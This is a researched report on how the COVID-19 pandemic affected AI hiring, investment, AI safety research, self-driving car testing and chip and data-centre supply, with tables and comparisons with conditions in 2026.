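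LinkedIn's data on people changing jobs are much more positive. Stanford HAI found that AI hiring grew in 2020 in all 14 countries in its sample, to an average of 2.2 times the 2016 rate. But LinkedIn counted anyone who listed AI skills and joined a new employer, whatever the new job was. An engineer who lost an AI job and took an ordinary programming job elsewhere would have counted as an AI hire.

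The Stanford economist Erik Brynjolfsson suggested in an interview with Stanford HAI that the American dip occurred because the US was further along in AI hiring than other countries, so its growth was levelling off. If that were the main cause, AI postings should have stayed flat in 2021. Instead, the state-by-state counts in Stanford HAI's 2022 edition add up to about 404,000 that year, 34 per cent more than in 2020 and 24 per cent more than in 2019. Some of that rise may come from better coverage of job sites, but a temporary shock explains the pattern better than a maturing market does.

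### Growth and layoffs at the large companies

Google told staff in April 2020 that it would slow hiring for the rest of the year, except in a few strategic areas. It had hired about 20,000 people in 2019 and had planned to hire a similar number in 2020. Microsoft paused hiring for some roles, but Facebook announced plans to hire 10,000 people for product and engineering jobs that year.

The table shows how many people each company employed, according to its filings. Microsoft's figures are for the end of June and the others for the end of December.

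| Company | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 118,899 | 135,301 | 156,500 | 190,234 |
| Facebook (Meta) | 44,942 | 58,604 | 71,970 | 86,482 |
| Microsoft | 144,000 | 163,000 | 181,000 | 221,000 |

Alphabet added about 16,400 people in 2020, nearly a fifth fewer than in 2019, and then about 21,200 in 2021. Its hiring slowdown therefore lasted less than a year. These totals include all staff, from salespeople to data-centre technicians, and Alphabet does not report how many worked on AI. OpenAI, which worked almost entirely on AI, grew from about 120 people in early 2020 to about 375 in January 2023.

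Stanford HAI's AI Index Report 2022 used LinkedIn figures to compare AI hiring with all hiring, and the ratio fell in most countries in 2021. This was most likely because other employers, who had stopped recruiting in 2020, had started again, so the figures don't necessarily show that AI hiring weakened just as these companies sped up.

The big layoffs came after the emergency had largely passed. Meta cut 11,000 jobs in November 2022, and in January 2023 Google announced 12,000 cuts and Microsoft 10,000. Google's cuts equalled about a sixth of the staff Alphabet had added since 2019. Julia Pollak, chief economist at the job site ZipRecruiter, said in January 2023 that technology companies still planned a lot of hiring in AI and machine learning (quoted in Tech Brew, *What businesses can learn from this year's Stanford AI Index*, 2023).

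AI's share of US job postings fell from 2.0 per cent in 2022 to 1.6 per cent in 2023, Stanford HAI reports. Lightcast, the successor to Burning Glass, thinks this was mainly because large AI employers such as Amazon posted fewer jobs overall, and because a higher share of Amazon's postings were for drivers and packers. In Britain, demand for AI skills dropped earlier, in 2022, and then recovered rapidly. *Skills or Degree?* (2023), which reports this pattern, links the drop to technology layoffs.

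OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, in the middle of this slump. Most AI job postings come from companies that use AI, and only a tiny fraction come from companies that train the largest models, so a fall in postings is weak evidence about progress in frontier AI. Demand for AI skills later grew far beyond its pandemic level. *Pay and Beyond* (2025) puts the share of US vacancies listing AI skills at 1 to 1.5 per cent before ChatGPT and nearly 3.5 per cent by the end of 2025.

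### Visas and foreign students

AI in North America relied heavily on people from abroad. International students earned 64.3 per cent of the new AI PhDs there in 2019, and 81.8 per cent of the foreign graduates in the United States stayed to work. Foreign graduates who stayed therefore made up roughly half of the new supply of AI PhDs.

In March 2020 the US government suspended routine visa services at its consulates. In June President Trump barred entry to most new holders of H-1B visas, the main route for skilled workers, and L-1 visas, which companies use to transfer staff from offices abroad. The ban lasted until the end of March 2021, although a judge exempted members of several large business groups in October 2020. It mainly kept out recruits living abroad. It did not apply to people already in the country or to student visas, so a foreign student finishing an AI doctorate at an American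 university could still take a job in the US.

Dany Bahar, Prithwiraj Choudhury and Britta Glennon estimated that announcing the visa ban cut the market value of the largest US companies by about $100 billion. That figure reflects investors' first reaction, not lost research. Companies could still employ the affected workers outside the United States. Glennon had found that multinationals responded to earlier H-1B limits by hiring more staff abroad, mainly in Canada, India and China. A visa ban can therefore move AI work out of the United States without stopping it.

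The number of foreign students enrolling for the first time at American universities fell by 46 per cent in the autumn of 2020, according to the Institute of International Education. It rose by 80 per cent the next year and passed its pre-pandemic level the year after. These figures cover all subjects and degrees, and some of the students who didn't enrol in 2020 had only postponed their arrival.

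In a rough worst case, where foreign entrants to AI doctorates also fell by 46 per cent and none of the missing students came later, the 2020 intake would have been about 29 per cent smaller than normal (0.64 × 0.46). Doctorates take five or six years, so universities would have had about 5 per cent fewer AI doctoral students in total. The missing graduates would have entered the job market around 2025 or 2026, when many other things were changing AI employment. Nobody seems to have measured a lasting effect on AI research, and one of this size would be hard to find.

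Some domestic students also interrupted their studies. Demand for introductory AI courses fell in 2019–20 at six of the eight American universities that Stanford HAI surveyed. Some of them attributed the drop to students taking leave during the pandemic, and others to changes in how they organized their courses.

### Company surveys

Surveys of businesses produced conflicting results on whether the pandemic delayed AI projects or sped them up. In June 2020 the consultancy McKinsey asked companies how the pandemic had affected their investment in AI. Half reported no effect, 27 per cent had increased their investment and slightly fewer had reduced it. In health care and pharmaceuticals, four times as many companies had increased their investment as had reduced it. Later that year PwC, another consultancy, found that 52 per cent of the American executives it surveyed had accelerated their plans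 to adopt AI.

Vanian (2021), in *Why corporate use of A.I. flatlined in 2020*, reported on a survey by the publisher O'Reilly Media. It found that 26 per cent of respondents had AI products earning revenue and 35 per cent were evaluating or testing AI, about the same as a year earlier. Rachel Roumeliotis, a vice president at O'Reilly, said that some companies had put off nonessential projects. Many had spent the money on urgent needs such as video-meeting software for staff at home.

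Much of the disagreement arises because the surveys asked different questions. McKinsey asked about changes in spending, PwC about plans and O'Reilly about how far projects had got. A company could speed up its plans and spend more in 2020 without having a finished product by early 2021. O'Reilly also had three times as many respondents as in its previous survey, and if the new respondents were mostly beginners in AI, they would have hidden progress among the others. McKinsey's adoption figures, just over half of organisations in 2020 and 58 per cent in 2019, are also hard to compare because the wording of the question changed.

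None of these surveys weighted companies by how much they spent, so a large bank that doubled its AI budget counted the same as a small shop that cancelled a chatbot. Total spending could therefore have risen while many ordinary companies waited.

### Private investment

Private investment in AI companies grew in 2020, but estimates of the growth have changed a great deal. Quid, which supplies the data for Stanford HAI's reports, keeps adding companies to its database, so later editions show more investment for the same years.

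| Edition | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI, 2021 | – | over $40 billion (+9.3%) | – | – |
| Stanford HAI, 2022 | – | – | $93.5 billion (more than doubled) | – |
| Stanford HAI, 2023 | $55.1 billion | $61.6 billion (+12%) | $125.4 billion (+103%) | $91.9 billion (−27%) |
| Stanford HAI, 2026 | $58.2 billion | $73.8 billion (+27%) | $145.4 billion (+97%) | $113.0 billion (−22%) |

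The often-quoted rise of 9.3 per cent is therefore out of date, and the current estimate is almost three times as high. Investment roughly doubled in 2021, according to every edition that covers that year.

Private AI investment shifted in 2020 towards businesses that the pandemic helped. In the 2021 edition, companies working on drugs and drug discovery received $13.8 billion, about a third of the total and 4.5 times as much as in 2019. Excluding them, investment fell by about a fifth, though this calculation uses the old totals and assumes that Quid's categories don't overlap, so the true fall may have been smaller. Online education also attracted unusually large sums, but investment in these two areas did little to help train larger language models.

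Stanford HAI also reported that total corporate investment in AI rose by 40 per cent in 2020, but this larger figure includes takeovers, which more than doubled. One was Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox. A takeover changes who owns a company but doesn't necessarily fund new research.

The pandemic may have had little to do with an apparent fall in the number of AI start-ups getting their first funding. The 2022 edition counts 1,051 newly funded AI companies in 2019, 762 in 2020 and 746 in 2021. The decline had begun in 2018, and the next edition raised the 2021 count to 1,669, apparently because small young companies take time to show up in the database.

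Most of the extra money in 2021 went into big deals. The number of funding rounds worth $100 million or more rose from 97 to 250, while the number below $50 million hardly changed. In 2022 investment fell by 35.5 per cent in the United States and 41.3 per cent in China, according to the 2023 edition. These figures include companies that few people would call AI developers, such as the Chinese electric car maker that received the largest private investment of 2022, $2.5 billion.

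### From low interest rates to AI start-ups

One explanation for the boom of 2021 is the emergency measures of 2020. In this account, low-cost borrowing and government spending raised share prices, high share prices drew investors into venture capital, and some of that money went to AI start-ups. The evidence is better for some of these steps than for others, and nobody appears to have estimated their combined effect.

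The Federal Reserve cut its main interest rate by 1.5 percentage points in March 2020, and Congress approved about $5 trillion in relief over the following year. Lower rates tend to raise share prices because they make profits expected far in the future worth more today. Ben Bernanke and Kenneth Kuttner estimated in 2005 that an unexpected cut of a quarter of a point raises American share prices by about 1 per cent. By that estimate, the March 2020 cuts would have added about 6 per cent, but the technology-heavy Nasdaq index rose by more than 40 per cent that year. Relief spending, the Federal Reserve's bond purchases and demand for online services presumably explain much of the rest, though their effects are hard to separate.

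There is also good evidence that share prices affect venture capital. Paul Gompers and colleagues found in 2008 that venture firms invest more in an industry when the stock market values it more highly, partly because they can then sell their stakes for more.

The evidence for the last step, from venture capital to AI, is timing. According to the data firm CB Insights, funding for AI start-ups and funding for start-ups in general both roughly doubled in 2021, then fell by about a third in 2022 as interest rates rose. AI companies therefore seem to have received a fairly constant share of start-up funding. Tech Brew, however, had found AI funding falling faster than the market by August 2022, and Ray Perrault, who co-directs the AI Index, told IEEE Spectrum (2023) that the team had not been able to determine whether AI start-ups lost more or less than others. Our World in Data's *Annual private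 investment in artificial intelligence (estimated)* (2025) also warns that interest rates and market sentiment can change these figures regardless of what happens in AI.

Total private investment in AI fell again in 2023, but funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold to $25.2 billion. Investors were excited enough to spend more on it even though interest rates were higher than in 2022.

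The companies training the largest models depended less on this cycle than ordinary start-ups did. Google and DeepMind could draw on Alphabet's profits, and Meta on its own. The private investment figures exclude this money. OpenAI had secured $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019, before the pandemic. Microsoft invested again in 2021 and announced a third deal, reportedly worth $10 billion, in January 2023, five days after its own layoffs.

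Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, was more exposed. It raised $580 million in April 2022, one of the largest private AI investments in the United States that year. Most of the money came from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had grown rich during the boom and went bankrupt that November.

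## Did work on AI safety slow or grow?

AI safety work grew during the pandemic, though probably less abruptly than the best-known count of the field suggests. Donors gave more in 2021 than in 2020, and many new organisations started in 2021 and 2022, but several older groups spent much less than planned. Most of the growth was not due to the virus but to other causes, mainly GPT-3 and the growing wealth of a few donors.

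### How many people worked on AI safety?

In 2025 Stephen McAleese estimated that AI safety had the equivalent of about 1,100 full-time workers, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in non-technical work such as policy research and advocacy. McAleese's estimates for 2022 were about 300 technical and 100 non-technical.

McAleese's chart of the technical AI safety field shows slow growth from 2010 to 2020 and rapid growth from about 2020, with an average of 21 per cent a year over the whole period. Taken at face value, the chart shows growth speeding up just as the pandemic began.

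The chart can't support that reading. McAleese estimated how many safety staff each organisation has now, from its website, LinkedIn and recent publications, and then used that number for every year since its founding. The chart therefore shows DeepMind with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. The bend in the curve reflects when organisations began, and shows very little about when people joined them. After someone who remembered the field in 2015 objected, McAleese conceded that the early figures were too high.

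A few groups also have a large effect on the bend. The list has only three technical groups that started in 2020, with 20 current staff between them, and nine that started in 2021, with 110 current staff, 40 of them at Anthropic.

For the 2022 estimate, McAleese assumed that each group's staff rose in a straight line from zero at its founding to the present number. The table applies both assumptions to the 2025 list of technical organisations.

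| Year | FTEs if staff numbers never changed | FTEs if staff rose steadily |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 130 | 60 |
| 2020 | 150 | 70 |
| 2021 | 260 | 90 |
| 2022 | 400 | 130 |
| 2023 | 530 | 220 |

The field grew by about 70 per cent in 2021 if each group's staff stayed constant, but by about 25 per cent if staff rose steadily. In the second case, growth was fastest in 2022 and 2023. The steady rise is the more realistic assumption, but it will be wrong for any group that hired most of its people early. The resulting total for 2022 is also far below the 300 people McAleese counted at the time, partly because that count included about 80 independent researchers and others outside the listed groups.

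Neither column contains head counts from 2020 or 2021, so they would not show a hiring freeze or a shrinking group. For example, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest safety groups, lost most of its engineers after it gave up on a disappointing research programme in late 2020, but the 2025 list has it at ten researchers throughout.

Vox estimated that about 50 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2020. A 2021 presentation put the number below 100, and estimates in 2022 ranged from 100 to 300. These rough estimates can't be combined into a trend because each defined the field differently. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, used one definition for both years when he estimated that there were about 30 researchers in 2017 and 100 in 2022. That is growth of 27 per cent a year, but it doesn't show whether growth sped up or slowed down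 in between.

Even by McAleese's method, growth in non-technical AI safety work did not change noticeably in 2020. It was roughly linear until about 2023, when it sped up. The starting figure of 100 people is also doubtful, since one reader went through the 2022 list and argued that about 55 was more accurate.

### Safety papers

Papers can at least be counted by year. The largest count comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* found about 30,000 articles from 2017 to 2022, with growth of 315 per cent over the period. ETO's *The state of global AI research* reports that AI research in general more than doubled over the same period.

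The total suggests that growth slowed during the pandemic. DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) puts the yearly number of AI safety papers at around 1,800 in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. Growth by the same percentage every year between those levels would give about 25,000 papers over the six years, and growth by the same number every year would give about 28,000. The actual total is higher than either, so more of the growth must have come early in the period and less in 2021 and 2022. This conclusion is tentative because the figures are rounded and databases usually lag, but it matches the slowdown in AI papers generally, and ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reports an especially big jump in 2023.

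Most of these papers have little to do with the work McAleese was counting. ETO used a very broad definition of AI safety and a machine-learning model to find articles that fit it, so the total includes topics such as gender bias and data poisoning. Figures in Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype a new study finds little research* imply that American authors alone wrote about 8,600 safety papers between 2017 and 2021, more than one or two hundred full-time researchers could have written. Much of the recent growth also came from countries with few organisations on McAleese's list. Between 2019 and 2024, the yearly number of safety articles rose by 365 per cent in China and 66 per cent in the United States, according to ETO's *AI safety* data page.

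*Researching Alignment Research* (2022) used a narrower count, covering alignment papers on arXiv and posts on the Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers publish informally. The number of new items rose from fewer than 20 in 2017 to a rate of more than 400 a year in 2022. Much of that increase reflects a change in where people published, since the forum only opened in 2018 and the number of posts there grew much faster than the number of arXiv papers.

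The same project's first analysis showed the number of alignment papers on arXiv falling after 2019, which could have been mistaken for a pandemic slump. *A descriptive, not prescriptive, overview of current AI Alignment Research*, the team's summary for other researchers, explains that the apparent fall came from the way they had collected the papers and that they corrected it in the published dataset.

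Counts of conference papers are the closest thing to a consistent yearly measure of safety work. A recent project used a language model to identify papers on the safety of advanced AI from the titles and abstracts of all papers accepted at NeurIPS, ICML and a third large conference, ICLR. It found 9 in 2019, 26 in 2020, 31 in 2021, 48 in 2022 and 101 in 2023. Safety's share of all accepted papers was 0.7 per cent in both 2020 and 2021, then started rising again. These counts are so small that half a dozen more or fewer papers would change the trend, and much safety work never goes to these conferences. The increases during the pandemic also look small compared with later ones, because the count reached 370 in 2024.

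### Grants

Funding for AI safety is easier to date than jobs because large funders publish their grants. Most of the money came from donors connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how money and careers can do the most good. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* quotes estimates that spending on AI safety was about $9 million in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019, and its own count for 2024 is about $111 million. Going by these estimates, which cover slightly different things, funding roughly doubled each year before the pandemic and then grew by a little over 20 per cent a year.

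The table gives estimates of AI-related grants from three funders. Open Philanthropy, the largest, gives away the fortune of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gets most of its money from Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype. The Long-Term Future Fund collects donations from many people and makes small grants.

| Funder | 2020 | 2021 |
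|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | $19 million | $68.5 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $1.2 million (first half only) | $13.8 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $1.0 million | $3.3 million |

Open Philanthropy's total more than tripled from 2020 to 2021, but $47 million of the 2021 money went to CSET, the Georgetown centre where Hwang worked, which mostly studies technology and national security. The rest came to about $21 million, hardly more than in 2020. CSET had also received a five-year grant of $55 million in 2019. A few multi-year grants like these can hide any change in the underlying work. Grilo (2022), in *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, fitted a straight line to the yearly totals and found them rising by about $9 million a year, but the line explained only 40 per cent of the variation. A dip caused by the pandemic would not be detectable in data this variable.

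The two smaller funds clearly grew, and they mattered more to newcomers than their size suggests. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, wrote in 2021 that working outside any organisation had become a realistic career, largely because of the Long-Term Future Fund.

All these sums are small by today's standards. *AI safety funder bulletin* forecasts far higher donations in 2026 than in 2025, with Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) more than doubling its own.

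### The organisations that started in 2020–2022

The new groups had a variety of aims, and most of their founders already worked on AI or AI safety.

| Organisation | Started | Founders | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI | 2020 | Online volunteers | Build a free alternative to GPT-3 |
| AI Safety Support | 2020 | JJ Hepburn, Linda Linsefors | Coach people entering the field |
| Anthropic | 2021 | Dario and Daniela Amodei and other former OpenAI staff | Train large models and study how to make them safe |
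| Alignment Research Center | 2021 | Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI | Work out in theory how people could supervise very capable AI |
| Redwood Research | 2021 | Nate Thomas, Bill Zito, Buck Shlegeris | Test theoretical safety ideas on working models |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | 2021, as an independent body | Allan Dafoe, from Oxford University | Study AI policy with more freedom from the university |
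| Conjecture | 2022 | Connor Leahy, Sid Black, Gabriel Alfour | Do alignment research as a company |

Some of this growth was people changing employers, so counting organisations by founding date overstates how many people joined the field. Most of OpenAI's safety team left around the end of 2020, including the founders of Anthropic and the Alignment Research Center. The Centre for the Governance of AI had already existed for years inside an Oxford institute. It left so that Dafoe could take a job at DeepMind and the centre could run its own affairs.

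The founders mostly gave reasons to do with AI itself. Dario Amodei said in 2023 that the group behind Anthropic had come to believe, while making GPT-2 and GPT-3, that models would keep improving with more compute and that scale alone would not make them safe. Christiano left OpenAI to do more theoretical work. Redwood wanted to make safety methods practical enough for ordinary AI teams to adopt.

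EleutherAI is the exception, since the pandemic helped to create it. Many of its members cared about safety, although it wasn't purely a safety group. Two of them, Leahy and Black, later started Conjecture, so the pandemic probably contributed to the founding of two of the seven organisations in the table. It was more of a nuisance for Anthropic. According to a 2025 profile by the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, the staff worked entirely over Zoom at first and later brought their own chairs to weekly lunches in a San Francisco park. The company was nevertheless publishing research by the end of 2021.

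### Unspent budgets and cancelled workshops

Established groups had a harder time. The table compares planned and actual spending at four of them. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley does technical research, and Ought, a San Francisco non-profit, was studying how to break hard questions into parts that people can check. The other two, Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) and Oxford's Global Priorities Institute (GPI), are university centres with wider interests. Their figures are for financial or academic years ending in 2020 and 2021.

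| Group | Planned, 2020 | Spent, 2020 | Planned, 2021 | Spent, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | $2.1 million | $1.65 million | $2.2 million | $1.25 million |
| Ought | $2.5 million | $1.2 million | $1.4 million | $1.4 million |
| CSER | £1.1 million | £0.85 million | £1.2 million | £1.3 million |
| GPI | £1.4 million | £0.85 million | £1.4 million | £1.0 million |

All four underspent in 2020, by between a fifth and a half. CHAI and GPI attributed this to the pandemic. Ought cited slower hiring and the end of its experiments with human participants, either of which could have been related to the virus. CSER and Ought were back on plan a year later, but CHAI fell further behind, spending 43 per cent less than planned.

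Unspent money is a poor measure of lost research, because travel, visits and events are the easiest things to cancel and researchers can keep writing papers without them. CHAI kept publishing a great deal in both years. A postponed hire does mean lost research, but the budgets don't separate salaries from travel.

MIRI, by contrast, spent more than planned. It set up places outside Berkeley where its researchers could live and work together in isolation, which few safety groups could have afforded. Its spending rose from about $6 million in 2019 to $7.5 million in 2020.

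The clearest setback to AI safety work was the loss of a series of workshops for computer scientists that MIRI ran with the Center for Applied Rationality, a training organisation. Each workshop brought mathematicians and programmers together for four days to discuss AI risk, and MIRI and other groups had hired some of the attendees. The pandemic stopped the workshops, and they had not resumed by the end of 2021.

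Some researchers also switched to studying the virus. Jan Brauner and Sören Mindermann, Oxford doctoral students with an interest in AI safety, led a large study of which government restrictions slowed infections most. The field had perhaps a hundred people, so even a few such switches would be noticeable, but nobody seems to have counted them.

Other troubles coincided with the pandemic but were not caused by it. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, once the best-known centre for research on risks from AI, stopped hiring in 2020. When it closed in 2024, the institute said that the university faculty it belonged to had frozen its hiring and fundraising after growing administrative difficulties between the two.

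### Online courses and reading groups

Some routes into AI safety closed during the pandemic, but cheaper ones opened. AI Safety Camp, which helps newcomers carry out a first research project, held its 2020 camp online instead of in Toronto. Its spending fell from about $23,000 in 2019 to $11,000 in 2020. Participants no longer needed a visa or a plane ticket, but they could not work together in person.

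The most important new program was an introductory AI safety course run by Effective Altruism Cambridge, a group based around the university. Each week, participants read assigned papers and discussed them over video in small groups led by someone who knew the field. By October 2021, the latest round had about 150 participants and 25 discussion leaders. That was large for a field with perhaps one or two hundred full-time technical researchers, although most participants were students trying out the subject.

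It is hard to say how much the pandemic contributed to this. The course needed only video calls and a reading list, so someone might well have started it anyway. But lockdowns had got students used to meeting online, and organisers in Cambridge could not have run the course in person in early 2021. Online groups also reached people far from Berkeley, Oxford and Cambridge, where most of the field's jobs and events were.

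It is also unclear whether the new routes replaced the old ones. The MIRI workshops chose people who were already skilled and introduced them to possible employers, which a weekly discussion group can't easily do. Any gain from the courses would have come later, since a student who joined one in 2021 might have needed several more years before taking a research job.

### GPT-3 and richer donors

GPT-3 gave people both a reason to join the field and something to work on. Before 2020, much alignment research dealt with hypothetical future systems or simple game-playing agents. Large language models could write fluent answers that misled users, so researchers could now study a version of the alignment problem directly. In 2021, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy argued for studying it by training models such as GPT-3 to be as helpful as their knowledge allowed, for instance when giving medical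 advice. In its first project, Redwood tried to stop a language model from adding violence to the stories it continued.

What people said at the time and the later record both suggest that GPT-3 contributed more than the lockdowns to the growth in safety work, though dates alone can't separate the two effects. Growth should have weakened after the lockdowns ended if they had been the main cause, but safety papers at the three conferences doubled in 2023 and more than tripled in 2024, after ChatGPT had shown the public what language models could do.

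Donors' wealth helped turn this interest into jobs. The field's main donors owned a lot of technology shares and cryptocurrency, which rose sharply in value in 2020 and 2021. Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave coins worth about $600 million on paper to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI and other large risks. Gifts of cryptocurrency also helped raise MIRI's reserves from about $13 million at the end of 2020 to $30 million a year later.

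Much of the new money went unspent for a time. CHAI's cash and pledged funding rose from $3.9 million to $11 million in 2021, even as its spending fell. Redwood said that more funding would not let it produce much more. Experienced people were scarcer than money at these groups, and training a researcher takes more than a year, so a rise in share prices could not quickly expand their work. New organisations and independent researchers benefited more, because they needed a first grant before they could start.

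The boom also left the field dependent on a few donors whose wealth was volatile. FTX's bankruptcy in November 2022 ended a fund that had given AI safety projects about $32 million between February and August that year.

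## Which conditions kept AI going, and do they still hold?

Five conditions helped AI keep advancing during 2020–2022. Most of the work could be done from home, chip factories and data centres kept running, and the virus killed few people of working age. Governments supported the economy while demand for digital services rose, and record training runs cost little relative to company budgets. Compared with 2020, losing staff in late 2026 would probably hurt AI progress less because AI systems now do part of the research, but an interruption to chips, construction, power or borrowing would hurt it more.

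### Working from home

Researchers working remotely had less contact with colleagues and perhaps fewer ideas, but they could still train models from home. Engineers who needed to test on roads or work with robots could not do so from home, so their fields show what happened where the crisis blocked access to equipment and test sites.

Self-driving cars are the best-documented case. VentureBeat (2020) reported that in March 2020 Waymo, Uber, Cruise, Aurora, Argo AI and Pony.ai suspended driverless programmes to limit contact between drivers and riders. Waymo at first stopped only the Phoenix taxis that needed a backup driver, according to South China Morning Post's *Self-driving firms including Waymo and Pony.ai suspend car tests*, but it then paused the whole service. Cruise closed its San Francisco sites, and Uber's engineers worked on simulators from home. Pony.ai stopped testing in California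 but, according to The Robot Report, planned to continue in Beijing and Guangzhou.

California makes companies report how far their test cars drive themselves on public roads. The reporting year runs from December to November.

| Year ending in November | Test miles | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2.05 million | |
| 2019 | 2.88 million | +40% |
| 2020 | just under 2 million | about −30% |
| 2021 | 4.1 million | about double |
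| 2022 | about 5.8 million | +41% |
| 2023 | 9.07 million | +57% |

The 2018 figure comes from Insurance Journal's *Testers in California Logged 2.8M Autonomous Miles Last Year* (2020), and the 2019 figure from California DMV (2020). The 2020 figure comes from CollisionWeek's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Reported Nearly 2 Million Test Miles in California* (2021), and the 2021 figure from dot.LA. The figures in the last two rows come from California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders Report a Record 9 Million Test Miles*.

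Test miles fell by about 30 per cent in 2020, while submissions to NeurIPS and ICML rose by 40 per cent or more. The disruption was sharper than the yearly total suggests, because the reporting year began three and a half months before the suspensions. If the cars kept to their 2019 pace until mid-March, they drove about 44 per cent below it for the rest of the year. If miles had kept growing by 40 per cent a year, companies would have reached the 2021 total in 2020 and the 2022 total in 2021. Road testing was therefore about a year behind that trend, and by 2023 the delay had shrunk to seven or eight months. The 40 per cent rate is a weak baseline because it comes from a single year's growth, but the delay is longer than any that is clear from compute or paper counts for the rest of AI.

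Most of the fall in California, however, came from one company. Waymo reported 1.45 million miles in 2019, and Government Technology gives its 2020 total as 629,000, a drop nearly as large as the whole state's. Cruise's mileage fell only from about 831,000 to 770,000. It had returned to the road within weeks by delivering meals for food banks, which counted as essential work. Waymo had a second test area in Phoenix and reopened there first, so some of its driving may have moved instead of stopping. Smaller companies were affected too, and the number of permit holders that reported no testing rose from 24 to 33. In 2021, Waymo's mileage in California nearly quadrupled.

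Miles driven also measure activity better than ability. California does not count driving in simulation or on private tracks. In October 2020, in the middle of the slump, Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix.

The evidence from robotics is patchier. Universities such as MIT closed most of their laboratories in mid-March 2020 to all but essential work. DARPA, the US military's research agency, cancelled the cave round of its underground robot contest that autumn and ran only the simulated version. Roboticists with no access to their machines presumably lost about as much research time as chemists and biologists, and far more than other computer scientists. Yet robotics was the fastest-growing AI category on arXiv that year. Some of those papers described experiments finished before the closures, and others needed only a simulator. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent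 Systems in Germany also let teams anywhere run their code on real robots in its laboratory.

Blocked access to buildings clearly slowed some experiments, but less than might be expected, because people found substitutes. Work on language models hardly needed any. This difference supports the view that AI kept progressing during the pandemic partly because so little of the work required anyone to be in a particular place.

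Most AI research could still move home in 2026. Self-driving cars have become less vulnerable because many now run with nobody at the wheel. Companies with testing permits covered more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to California DMV (2026). But tighter security has made some other work harder to move home. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI, fearing theft, had put some of its technology on isolated, offline computers and restricted parts of its offices with fingerprint scanners. Staff can't reach those computers from home. A company could relax such rules in an emergency, but it would have to weigh the delay from keeping them against the risk of losing its most valuable secrets.

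### Keeping factories and data centres running

TSMC's factories and the big cloud companies' data centres ran throughout the pandemic, partly because governments chose to let them. In March 2020 the US government's list of essential workers included data-centre operators, and many state and local orders followed it. Yangtze Memory, a chipmaker in Wuhan, kept producing through the city's lockdown under a special exemption. Chip plants suit such exemptions because machines do most of the handling and the people inside already wear masks and full-body suits in filtered air.

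Construction had no such protection, and Facebook cut its planned investment for 2020 by about a sixth when building sites closed. Similar closures would matter much more today. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta expect to invest more than $720 billion in 2026, nearly three times as much as in 2024, according to Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*. That is almost eight times what they spent in 2020. If all four cut their plans by a sixth, they would remove about $120 billion, more than they invested in all of 2020.

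Builders are already struggling to keep up without a crisis. Fitzgerald (2026) notes in *Follow the CAPEX* that Microsoft lowered its planned spending for 2026 by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were delivering capacity late. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, and the record for power capacity at one site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. On schedules this tight, a three-month halt in construction would soon reduce the supply of compute.

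The industry also depends more on its newest chips than it did when the pandemic began. Facebook's main research cluster at that time dated from 2017. World AI computing capacity roughly tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so about two-thirds of the capacity at the end of that year was less than twelve months old. Epoch AI reports that the capacity chipmakers add each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, down from roughly six times in 2023. Even so, a halt in deliveries now would deprive developers of a much larger share of the compute they were counting on for the next year than a halt in 2020 would have.

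Memory is the scarcest input in the AI supply chain. AI accelerators need high-bandwidth memory, which chipmakers build by stacking memory chips. It makes up 63 per cent of an AI chip's component costs, up from 52 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Three companies, Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, make nearly all of it, and they have diverted so much capacity to it that ordinary memory for phones and computers has been in short supply since 2024.

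The current memory shortage comes from AI demand and affects a component in every accelerator, whereas the pandemic shortage mostly spared accelerators. There is little spare stock if a South Korean plant has to close. But AI companies now pay more than other buyers and have signed long contracts, so if a crisis cut memory production by a tenth, makers of phones and laptops would probably absorb most of the loss.

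Electricity used to be a minor cost for AI and is now a serious constraint. Epoch AI estimates that AI computing draws tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to the state of New York. In 2020 power companies took unusual steps to protect the few people who can run a grid. New York's grid operator had 37 staff live at its control centres that spring so that an outbreak could not disable a whole shift. Falling demand for electricity made their job easier. Data centres have backup generators, but these cover hours or days, and running them for months would require steady fuel deliveries. The grid held up everywhere that mattered to AI during COVID-19, so the pandemic provides no evidence of how a grid failure would affect AI.

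### Deaths by age

COVID-19 killed mainly people who had retired. The table shows COVID-19 deaths in the United States by age from 2020 to 2023, using provisional counts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

| Age | Share of US COVID-19 deaths |
|---|---|
| Under 30 | 1% |
| 30–49 | 6% |
| 50–64 | 18% |
| 65–74 | 22% |
| 75 and over | 53% |

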